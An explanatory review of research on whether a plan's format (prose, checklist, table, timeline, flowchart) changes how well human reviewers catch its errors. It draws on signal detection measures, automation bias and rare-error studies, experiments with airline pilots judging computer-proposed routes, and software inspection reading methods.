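# How the Presentation of a Plan Affects Whether Reviewers Find Its Errors

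## What reviewing a plan involves and how missed errors are counted

In plan review, a person checks a proposed course of action and can approve, change or reject it. A plan here is a description of steps or of rules that the steps must obey. Pilots review routes that a computer proposes, engineers inspect software designs before anyone builds them, and many AI assistants list their intended steps and wait for the user's approval. The same plan can appear as a paragraph, a checklist, a table or a drawing. Designers choose among these formats partly in the hope that reviewers will find more errors and approve fewer bad plans. Few experiments directly test whether format has this effect with automated plans, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as reading mammograms or following emergency procedures, and only partly applies to plan review.

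Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing a plan written by generative AI differs from checking a single answer. The reviewer has to judge whether the system's whole approach suits the request. This is demanding, and reviewers may be tempted to skip it when the plan is coherent and plausible.

### A lunch plan with four errors

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to arrange lunch for twelve people in a meeting room on Friday at 12:30, and mentions that one guest has a nut allergy. The assistant proposes this:

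> On Thursday at 10:00, order lunch for ten from the corner café. At 11:00, email the guests the room number. At 14:00, book the meeting room. On Friday at 12:00, collect the food from the café, and at 12:30 serve lunch.

The plan contains a wrong value (ten lunches for twelve people), a missing step (nobody tells the café about the allergy), a wrong order (the email with the room number goes out before there is a room) and a false assumption (the café, as it happens, closes on Fridays). Here is the same plan as a checklist:

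- ☐ Thursday 10:00: order lunch for ten from the corner café
- ☐ Thursday 11:00: email the guests the room number
- ☐ Thursday 14:00: book the meeting room
- ☐ Friday 12:00: collect the food from the café
- ☐ Friday 12:30: serve lunch

As a table:

| Day | Time | Action | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 10:00 | Order lunch | For ten, from the corner café |
| Thursday | 11:00 | Email the guests | Room number |
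| Thursday | 14:00 | Book a room | Meeting room |
| Friday | 12:00 | Collect the food | From the café |
| Friday | 12:30 | Serve lunch | |

As a timeline, with one line for each half hour:

```
Thursday  10:00  o  Order lunch for ten from the corner café
          10:30  |
          11:00  o  Email the guests the room number
          11:30  |
          12:00  |
          12:30  |
          13:00  |
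          13:30  |
          14:00  o  Book the meeting room

Friday    12:00  o  Collect the food from the café
          12:30  o  Serve lunch
```

And as a flowchart:

```
[Thu 10:00  Order lunch for ten from the corner café]
                        ↓
[Thu 11:00  Email the guests the room number]
                        ↓
[Thu 14:00  Book the meeting room]
                        ↓
[Fri 12:00  Collect the food from the café]
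                        ↓
[Fri 12:30  Serve lunch]
```

The four errors call for different checks. The reviewer can catch the wrong number by comparing one entry with the request. Catching the wrong order requires the reviewer to consider two steps together and know that one depends on the other. The café's opening hours appear in neither the plan nor the request, so the reviewer has to think to ask about them.

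Leaving out the allergy is an error of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal work done with AI, contrasts such errors with errors of commission, like an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up. Nothing in a document shows what it leaves out, and the paper concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That seems too strong for the lunch, since the manager's request mentions the allergy and anyone who rereads it can spot the gap. The conclusion fits better where nobody has written the requirements down.

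People also do not always miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. A study that planted only wrong values would not have measured how often reviewers missed omissions.

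### Separating format from content

To show that a format helps, we have to compare versions with the same content. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) makes the standard distinction between two kinds of equivalence. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. The five versions of the lunch plan are informationally equivalent, because a reader could reconstruct any of them from any other. Whether they are computationally equivalent depends on what the reader has to do with them.

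Larkin and Simon divide that work into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the pieces of information that belong together. A text presents them in sequence, sometimes far apart, while a diagram groups them by location, so a reader who looks in the right place often finds everything needed there. Recognition means matching that information to something the reader already knows. A column of coordinates and a plotted curve can hold the same points, but a reader sees a peak at once only in the curve. Inference means drawing a conclusion from the assembled facts, and Larkin and Simon think it depends much less on the display.

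In the lunch plan, the timeline makes the three-hour gap between the email and the booking visible without any subtraction. It does not tell the reader that an email with a room number needs a room. That knowledge the reader must bring, and Larkin and Simon stress how much this matters: a chess expert sees an open file on the board where a novice sees some empty squares, and physics students who have not learned to reason from diagrams get little use from them. On this account a change of format should help most with errors that are on the page but scattered, and least with the allergy and the café's hours, which are equally absent from all five versions. This is a prediction from theory. Larkin and Simon built models of problem solving and compared how much work each representation required; they did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. (A later theory, cognitive fit, adds that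 a format helps when it matches the kind of judgment a task requires.)

Many experiments change format and content together. For example, a designer might add a column headed "Dietary needs" to the table, and its empty cells would reveal the missing step. Or the designer might add a diamond to the flowchart with the question "Is the café open on Friday?", which would draw attention to the false assumption. If reviewers of the flowchart then find more errors than readers of the paragraph do, the experimenter cannot tell whether the arrows or the question helped. The difference may not matter to a company that only wants its lunches to go well, but it has practical consequences because anyone can add the same question to a paragraph in one sentence.

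### Counting what reviewers catch and what they reject

The obvious measure of review is the detection rate, the share of flaws, or of flawed plans, that reviewers find. If a reviewer sends the plan back after noticing only the wrong number of lunches, one of its four flaws, the detection rate is 100% when counting plans but 25% when counting flaws.

The detection rate needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of sound plans that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would catch every flawed one. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. They seldom acted on their doubts, though, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI output was wrong and 17% where it was right. An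 experiment may record only whether reviewers notice a problem or only whether they act on it.

The approval rate, the share of all plans that reviewers accept, is even less informative by itself. Reviewers may approve 90% of plans because they checked carefully and the plans were good, or because they carelessly missed the errors in bad plans.

Signal detection theory combines the two useful rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that a judge forms an impression of each item's strength, which here means how wrong a plan looks. Flawed plans look worse on average than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. The judge sets a threshold, called the criterion, and rejects any plan that looks worse than that. Performance therefore depends on how far apart the distributions are (sensitivity) and where the threshold is (response bias).

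Let H be the share of flawed plans that reviewers reject and F the share of sound plans that they reject. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means reviewers cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones, and larger values mean they can tell them apart better. A positive c means reviewers lean towards approval.

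Now take 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed, and let comparable groups of reviewers see them in format A or format B.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Flawed plans approved | 8 | 12 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 86% |
| H | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| d′ | about 1.53 | about 1.71 |
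| c | about 0.51 | about 1.11 |

Reviewers who use format B are more accurate than those who use format A and slightly better at distinguishing flawed plans from sound ones (sensitivity). But they let through 50% more flawed plans because their threshold is higher, meaning they want much stronger grounds before they reject a plan. If they rejected sound plans as often as users of format A do, the model predicts that they would catch about 13 of the 20 flawed plans, one more than users of format A catch. Changing the instructions or the penalty for a wrong rejection might therefore solve the problem without changing format B.

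Which format is better as things stand depends on costs. Format B saves six needless rejections and lets through four more flawed plans, so format A is preferable whenever a missed flaw costs more than one and a half times as much as a false alarm. For a lunch it may not. For a drug order it surely does. (With only 20 flawed plans, a difference of four could also easily be chance.)

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and approve-or-reject data are not enough to test this. If reviewers catch every flawed plan, or reject no sound one, the z value becomes infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of flawed plans and the number of sound plans.

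Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. In the definitions above, a hit is rejecting a flawed plan. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead counts a hit when a person accepts correct AI advice after at first disagreeing with the AI. The sign of c therefore has the opposite meaning in that study, and a high hit rate reflects willingness to follow good advice but does not measure how well people catch bad advice.

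In practice, the threshold can change while sensitivity stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further aids, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly among the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower threshold for declaring a theme present than people without AI. The group with only exploratory tools did not differ reliably from people without AI. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the recommendations. However, the absence of a significant difference does not prove that sensitivity was equal, and some groups received explanations that others lacked,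 so the displays did not all contain the same information.

### Over-reliance, automation bias and misplaced confidence

Over-reliance means accepting an automated output that is wrong, whatever the reason. A manager over-relies by approving the lunch plan after looking for errors in good faith and missing the problem with the café's hours, or by approving it without reading past the first line.

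One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search and judgment. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of each gap probably reflects help from the right suggestions, which a comparison with unaided readers would separate from the harm done by the wrong ones.

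Misplaced confidence is high confidence in a wrong judgment. It matters because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong judgment has no reason to check it again. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work on twelve people. They found no meaningful gain in accuracy, but when participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Researchers need to report confidence separately for right and wrong judgments, because an average confidence score would not show this change.

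### When errors are rare

Experimenters often make half of their test items faulty because this yields the most data for a given number of judgments. If only one plan in a hundred were flawed, a reviewer would have to read 2,000 plans to see 20 flawed ones.

A ranking of formats by accuracy may not hold when the share of flawed plans changes, even if reviewers keep the same H and F. In the worked example, format B is more accurate when 20% of plans are flawed, 86% to 84%. When half are flawed, format A is more accurate, 75% to about 69%. The order switches at roughly 27%. If only 1% were flawed, a reviewer who approved every plan unread would be 99% accurate, well above either group.

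Reviewers also change their behaviour when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The fourteen radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant.

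Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because it should have been higher in the clinic, where patients seemed real.

Reading a plan is not much like searching an image, so a study that used text is helpful here. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job, with attacks hidden among them at rates of 1%, 5% or 20%. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock conclude that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people get worse at catching those that remain. Plan reviewers could likewise get worse at catching errors if planning software improves until its errors are rare.

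Reviewers may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error if it is rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees wrong numbers but almost never sees steps in the wrong order might stop checking the order.

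Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the answer matters for plan review. The usual explanation is that people shift their criterion towards answering "nothing here". Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the shift depends on feedback. Their participants judged whether coloured dots were blue while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People became more reluctant to say "blue" when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing when they were not. Their ability to tell blue dots from others (d′) hardly changed with or without feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to searching for a letter T among Ls. Rare targets led to more misses with feedback, but without it Cox found more false alarms and no reliable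 change in misses.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, also used Ts and Ls and gave no feedback, but still found more misses when targets appeared in 10% of trials than in 50%. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the effect. Cox compared 20% with 80%, and this difference in rates may account for some of the disagreement between the studies.

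People who approve plans at work usually get one-sided feedback. A rejected plan never runs, so nobody learns whether it was sound, while an approved plan may fail days later or fail without anyone tracing the failure to the plan. None of these experiments reproduces that pattern. Detection rates measured with half the plans flawed are probably too high for settings where flaws are rare, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the overestimate is the same for a paragraph as for a flowchart.

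## Airline pilots offered a poor route by a computer

Airline crews often change their route in flight, for instance to get around a storm, and a computer can propose a new route for them to accept or reject. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave thirty airline pilots such a program and included a case in which the researchers knew its proposal was bad. The experiment resembles plan review at work, since experts had to judge a concrete plan with a known flaw, but it is less useful as a test of format because every pilot saw the plan on the same displays. It mainly concerns what happens when reviewers see a machine's plan before forming their own.

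The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially and 1,800 in military aircraft. Layton and colleagues assigned them at random to three versions of the program, ten to each. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. Each pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The program used two screens. The left one showed a map of the United States with the aircraft's position and up to four possible routes. The pilot could zoom in on a region and overlay storm radar, clouds, fronts and winds, either current or forecast for an hour later. The right screen showed a flight log, laid out like a spreadsheet, with the altitude, speed, arrival time, remaining fuel and worst turbulence for each leg of a route. Below the log, a summary compared the routes by total time, distance and fuel left on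 arrival.

With the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the program filled in altitudes, times and fuel. With the on-request version, they could also set a destination and limits on turbulence and precipitation, then ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and displayed a proposed route as soon as the case opened. The experimenter told pilots in this group that they could accept that route, keep the original one or develop their own.

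In *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, an early presentation of the project, Smith, Layton and McCoy asked whether graphics would help pilots solve problems by eye, citing Larkin and Simon. They also asked whether the computer should propose whole plans. The 1994 experiment varied only the computer's role in proposing plans.

### A forecast treated as certain

In Case 3, an airliner has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms are scattered across a wide area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms is directly in its path, so the pilot has to go around it to the east or west.

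The program treated the forecast as certain and looked for the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation. It found one to the east, through a gap between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown and joined while the aircraft was between them. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the program proposed a more reasonable route to the west.

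Engineers call a program brittle if it works in the situations its designers provided for and fails in others. This program failed because, as a simplification, it did not account for how wrong a forecast might be. Layton and colleagues knew this and chose the case, which used real weather data, to find out whether pilots would consider that uncertainty themselves.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the poor eastern route, compared with three with the on-request version and four with the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says more dramatically that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That ratio matches the counts, but it rests on a difference of three people and would have been two if one more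 sketching pilot had chosen the eastern route. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p of about 0.30 for four in ten against one in ten. This means a gap at least that large would appear in about three experiments in ten even if the versions made no difference.

"Accept" is also the wrong word for the sketching pilot, who drew the eastern route himself without seeing a proposal. His group provides a baseline for how often pilots make this mistake unaided. Since the on-request and automatic groups differed by only one pilot, the counts are almost no evidence on whether an unprompted proposal does more harm than a requested one.

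### How the proposal changed what pilots considered

In Case 3, pilots with a ready-made route looked at about as much information as the other pilots, at least as measured by the displays they opened. All thirty looked at the storm radar, and the groups did not clearly differ in their use of the other displays. The think-aloud records suggest that the groups differed in how closely they examined the map and what they tried to learn from it.

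Case 1 shows this best. A line of storms blocked a flight from the Portland area to the Chicago area, and all thirty pilots went north of it. The program's route turned south again close behind the storm. Nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups that could get proposals took that route, but only two of the sketching pilots did, and six stayed farther north. To draw a route, sketching pilots had to pick the next leg at a navigation point near the storm. They zoomed in to do so, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who took the program's route mostly judged it on the map of the whole country and checked its time and fuel. One was satisfied that it gave him "a shorter flight plan and plenty of fuel at arrival", and said nothing to indicate that he had considered an error in the forecast.

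Both choices were reasonable in Case 1. In Case 3, a pilot who did not question the forecast could end up flying between two storms. Yet the pilots with the automatic version did consider alternatives to its proposal, and nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three in the on-request group. One of the nine compared the proposed route's time, fuel and turbulence with those of the original before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third, so he chose the eastern route instead. In the debriefing he said he preferred the western one.

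Several others in his group also rejected the western route because of a single fault, then accepted the computer's proposal without testing it as severely. Automation bias does not describe this well, because these pilots did search for themselves. Taking the proposed route was over-reliance, but Layton and colleagues consider that label too shallow to guide design. They argue that seeing a finished route changed which comparisons the pilots made, and therefore whether they thought about uncertainty at all.

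A pilot could make a similar mistake without a proposal. The sketching pilot who went east chose one leg at a time, each time preferring the one that looked safer locally, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. (Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects: a person discards options on one criterion at a time.)

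The records also show that some pilots planned the first part of the flight on the forecast map when they needed the current weather. They seemed unaware of which map they had open, and Layton and colleagues recommend making the map's label very conspicuous. All three versions had this display fault, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but it is the closest the experiment comes to a finding about visual presentation.

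### Where the proposals helped

| Choice (of ten pilots per version) | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: went north, the slightly faster way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met another line of storms. The southern part looked smaller, which tempted pilots to go that way, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four pilots in the sketching group chose a southern route. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. The program's route took the winds into account, so a pilot who accepted it benefited even if he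 had not looked at them.

Sketching could also be laborious. In Case 3, two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another pilot routed the aircraft east around the entire storm area, which used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route.

Case 4 had no clear right answer. Going north of a storm near Dallas saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of thunderstorms, and the storm was drifting toward that route. Pilots with the automatic version chose north somewhat more often, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues judged every route chosen in Cases 1, 2 and 4 acceptable.

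Pilots with the automatic version were also more likely to accept a good route than a poor one, with nine in ten taking the program's route in Case 1 and four in ten taking it in Case 3. This is not a proper measure of their sensitivity to plan quality, because there was only one case of each kind and the storms differed too. Still, the difference suggests that they did not approve whatever appeared on the screen.

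Whether such a program does more good than harm depends on how often it fails. An airline would presumably tolerate far fewer than one poor proposal in four. If failures were rarer, the fuel savings would matter more, but pilots might also be less likely to catch the failures, as people were with rare cancers and rare email attacks.

### What the design leaves open

Unlike the others, the sketching version withheld the program's proposal and made the pilot examine the map leg by leg. Either difference could have prompted the doubts about the forecast. An experimenter could separate the two by having some pilots sketch a route before seeing the program's, but no group in the 1994 experiment had to work in that order.

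Another difficulty is that the cases came in a fixed order, with the poor route after two cases in which the program had proposed good ones. This may have raised the pilots' trust, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. Pilots who saw the poor route first might have been more suspicious of it.

Layton and colleagues propose that a program display its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest that it could warn the pilot when a route passes close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea. They caution that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor.

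### Later experiments

The same research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan and monitor flights. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe it as otherwise identical to the pilot study. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, then reported on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. They concluded that seeing a proposal early in their own evaluation affects how people assess the situation and weigh the alternatives, and that a poor proposal can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The pilots are probably those from the original study, so the dispatchers are the new evidence. Their results extend the finding to another profession, but they were tested with the same program and the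 same kind of flaw.

If the problem is that reviewers see the computer's plan too early, making their own plan first should help. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested this in *Weasel* with 18 members of the US armed forces, who had to list the courses of action open to an enemy. In one of three scenarios, their planning program, Weasel, left out every option in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Depending on the procedure, participants either saw Weasel's list first, or made their own and could then revise it or choose between the two lists.

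Five people repeated Weasel's omission (another passage in the paper gives the number as three), and four of the five had made their own list first. Hayes and colleagues conclude that planning first did not protect people, but the numbers are too small to settle this either way. Two of the three procedures began with the person's own list, so if the design was balanced, about 12 of the 18 people planned first in this scenario. Four of those 12 repeated the omission, compared with one of the other six. Average solution quality did not fall in the flawed scenario, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of options may be less dangerous than a single risky route.

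*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) is the closest modern counterpart and gives stronger evidence that recommendations can mislead. In the study, 32 professional pilots used a flight simulator with a tablet beside it that showed nearby airports on a map and in a table. Eight pilots had only the map and table. Another eight also received recommended airports in an emergency, with possible problems highlighted in yellow and red. A third group of eight had highlights throughout the flight but no recommendations, and the last eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began.

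In the scenario with a poor recommendation, Hamburg airport closes about an hour before landing and the program recommends Hanover, the usual alternative. It does not account for other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which will also divert there and fill the airport. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the program used only the information in the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of eight with the plain map and table, a statistically significant difference. Four of eight did so with highlights alone and three of eight with both highlights and recommendations, but neither result differed significantly from the plain version.

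Two pilots in the group given recommendations alone thought of the traffic. Both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and considered their own options. This fits the idea that thinking independently protects against a poor proposal, but the pilots chose how to proceed, and careful pilots may be more likely both to think independently and to remember traffic. The program also had a benefit in an earlier scenario with an engine failure, where pilots in the three assisted groups decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain version. The smallest difference, for recommendations alone, was not significant at the usual 5% level.

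The highlights are more direct evidence about format. Berlin was a sound choice, but its runways were slightly wet, which the program marked in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the same condition in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those with highlights also considered it harmless but found the colour hard to ignore. One of them, who had no recommendations, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and looked at Hanover partly for that reason. The red also conveyed the program's judgment that the runway was a possible problem, so even this comparison changes content along with colour.

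## Checklists and role-based reading in software inspections

A software inspection is a formal review in which engineers read a document to find errors before they spread into later work. Experiments on inspections usually keep the format of the documents fixed and change only the reading instructions. They can therefore measure the effect of a list of questions or a reading task separately from the effect of the display, which the studies of pilots could not do.

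Most of the documents in these experiments are plans, either requirements that a program must meet or designs for a program that nobody has built yet. The task differs from reviewing a machine-written plan in three ways. People wrote the documents, the reviewers knew that there were errors to find, and they listed defects without having to approve or reject anything.

### Three ways to read a document

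*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes the usual stages of an inspection. Inspectors read the document, often alone, and record each defect they find. They may then meet to combine their lists and discard false reports. The author then corrects the document. Earlier studies had found that inspectors discover few new defects in meetings, so research has concentrated on how inspectors read.

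Inspectors rely on their own experience in unguided (or "ad hoc") reading, while in checklist-based reading they answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the document. The checklist in the lunch example instead listed the plan's own steps, and a pilot's checklist lists actions to carry out.

In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will later depend on the document and produces something that person would need. An inspector in the tester's role writes test cases, one in the designer's role sketches a design, and one in the user's role drafts a manual. Each inspector also answers a few questions written for that role. The inspectors then pool their findings, on the theory that several narrow but deep readings will together cover the document.

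Laitenberger and colleagues list four weaknesses of checklists. Checklist questions usually come from past errors, so inspectors may miss new kinds. Checklists often have too many questions and little advice on how to answer them. They don't require inspectors to write down their analysis, so nobody can repeat it. Every inspector also has to check everything, and the detail can obscure the important points. A good checklist author could reduce the first two weaknesses.

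### One requirement read both ways

Suppose the requirements for a parking garage include this sentence:

> When a driver inserts a ticket at the exit and pays the fee shown, the barrier opens.

The sentence leaves out when the barrier closes. If programmers build exactly what it describes, the barrier will stay open after the first driver pays, and everyone behind can drive through without paying.

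An inspector might have a checklist with these questions:

1. Are all terms used consistently?
2. Does every quantity have a unit?
3. Is any necessary information missing?

An inspector can easily answer all three questions in a few seconds and see nothing wrong. The third question covers the omission but doesn't give the inspector a way to look for it. A more specific question would probably reveal it: "For everything that opens or starts, does the document say when it closes or stops?" However, someone has to think of that question in advance, perhaps because a team forgot to close a gate on an earlier project.

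An inspector who reads as a tester has to write down what should happen in particular situations:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A driver inserts a valid ticket and pays | The barrier opens |
| That car leaves, and a second driver arrives without paying | ? |

The tester wants to write "the barrier is closed" in the last cell, but nothing in the requirement makes it close. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues gave their testers instructions that included five questions. The first, which applies here, is whether the reader has all the information needed to identify what to test and by what criteria. The others are whether another requirement would lead to a contradictory result, whether the test will yield the correct value in the correct units, whether a programmer could interpret the requirement differently, and whether the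 requirement makes sense given the general description of the system.

A designer would probably notice the same omission when working out how the barrier gets from open back to closed. Someone drafting the user's manual might not, because a driver only needs to know "pay, then drive out." The tester will also miss it if they stop after the first test. Perspective-based reading gives reviewers more chances to notice what is missing because they have to use the requirement, but it takes effort, and how well it works depends on the role.

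### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested the method on professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 12 in a pilot run in November 1994 and another 14 in a second run in June 1995. Each developer read four requirements documents with planted defects. Two were generic, describing a cash machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's field of flight dynamics. On the first day the developers used their usual technique, which NASA had developed over the years around a set of typical concerns. Two days later they learned to read as a designer, tester or user and applied that role to two new documents.

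Everyone read alone, so the researchers estimated what teams would find by forming every possible team of three on paper and counting each defect that at least one member had found. A perspective team needed one person in each role, while a team using the usual technique could be any three people who had used it. The researchers then swapped developers between the two groups in every possible way to see how often chance alone would give perspective teams an advantage as large as the one observed.

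| Run and documents | One reader, usual technique | One reader, perspective | Team of three, usual technique | Team of three, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, generic | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

At the 5% level, both team differences were statistically significant in 1995 (p = 0.0007 for the generic documents and 0.039 for the NASA ones), but neither was in 1994. Among individual readers, only the 1995 difference on generic documents was significant.

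Two other differences in the table are larger than the effect of the reading method. Three people using their usual technique found roughly twice as many defects as one person. Detection in the NASA documents rose from about 14% in the pilot to about 50% in 1995, whichever method people used. Between the runs, Basili and colleagues shortened the 27-page documents, added training before each one, and moved the developers from their desks to a classroom. The two runs involved different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that length, practice and interruptions can matter more than the reading method.

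The design also makes it hard to isolate the benefit of perspectives. Developers always used the usual technique first, because the researchers feared they could not forget the new method once they had learned it. Any improvement from practice would therefore look like a benefit of perspectives, and no group used the usual technique on both days to measure that improvement.

The order of documents within each day adds to the problem. On the first day everyone read a NASA document and then a generic one, and on the second day they reversed the order. The developers therefore read the generic documents second with their usual technique but first with perspectives. The Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a reanalysis of the original data, found that developers detected a higher percentage of faults in the first document of each day, and that perspective-based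 reading had no noticeable effect on detection. Basili and colleagues had warned that tiredness might inflate the improvement on generic documents, where they found the only significant gain for individuals. However, the reanalysis concerned individual readers, and the main benefit expected of the method is better coverage by teams.

### Bosch developers and a test with design diagrams

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich compared perspective-based reading with a written checklist and balanced the order in which developers used the two methods. The participants were 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment, in three runs of 20 people each. They inspected program code alongside a specification that the researchers treated as correct. This task is less like plan review than the NASA task, because the developers checked finished code against a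 plan.

The checklist had 27 questions on a single page, such as whether all variables had been declared before use. For the perspective method, one member of each pair read as a tester, designing test cases and working through them mentally. The other read as a code analyst, working out what each function did and comparing that with the specification. Each developer used both methods on different pieces of code, which contained between 8 and 16 known defects. In each run, one group of ten started with the checklist and the other group started with a perspective.

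Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, and they did better with perspectives in all three runs. The published effect sizes and standard deviations imply gaps of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. The paper reports a combined p-value of 0.000016 for the three runs, which seems to be an error, because the method the researchers used, Fisher's, gives about 0.001 for these data. That is still strong evidence against chance, though people were assigned to groups by schedule rather than at random.

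Developers spent longer reading with a perspective than with the checklist in the first run (an average of 146 minutes versus 115), but less time in the third (151 versus 168). In all three runs, pairs needed less reading time per defect with perspectives. The Bosch developers found fewer defects with the checklist, but 57% of them said it was the easiest method to use, and only 18% chose perspectives.

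*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar test with designs drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software. The participants were 18 practitioners who had mostly worked as programmers and had never taken part in an inspection. One design was for an online quiz and the other for a shop's sales system, with about 20 planted defects in each. Teams of three found 43% of the defects with a checklist and 58% when they read from the perspectives of a designer, a tester and an implementer (the person who will write the code).

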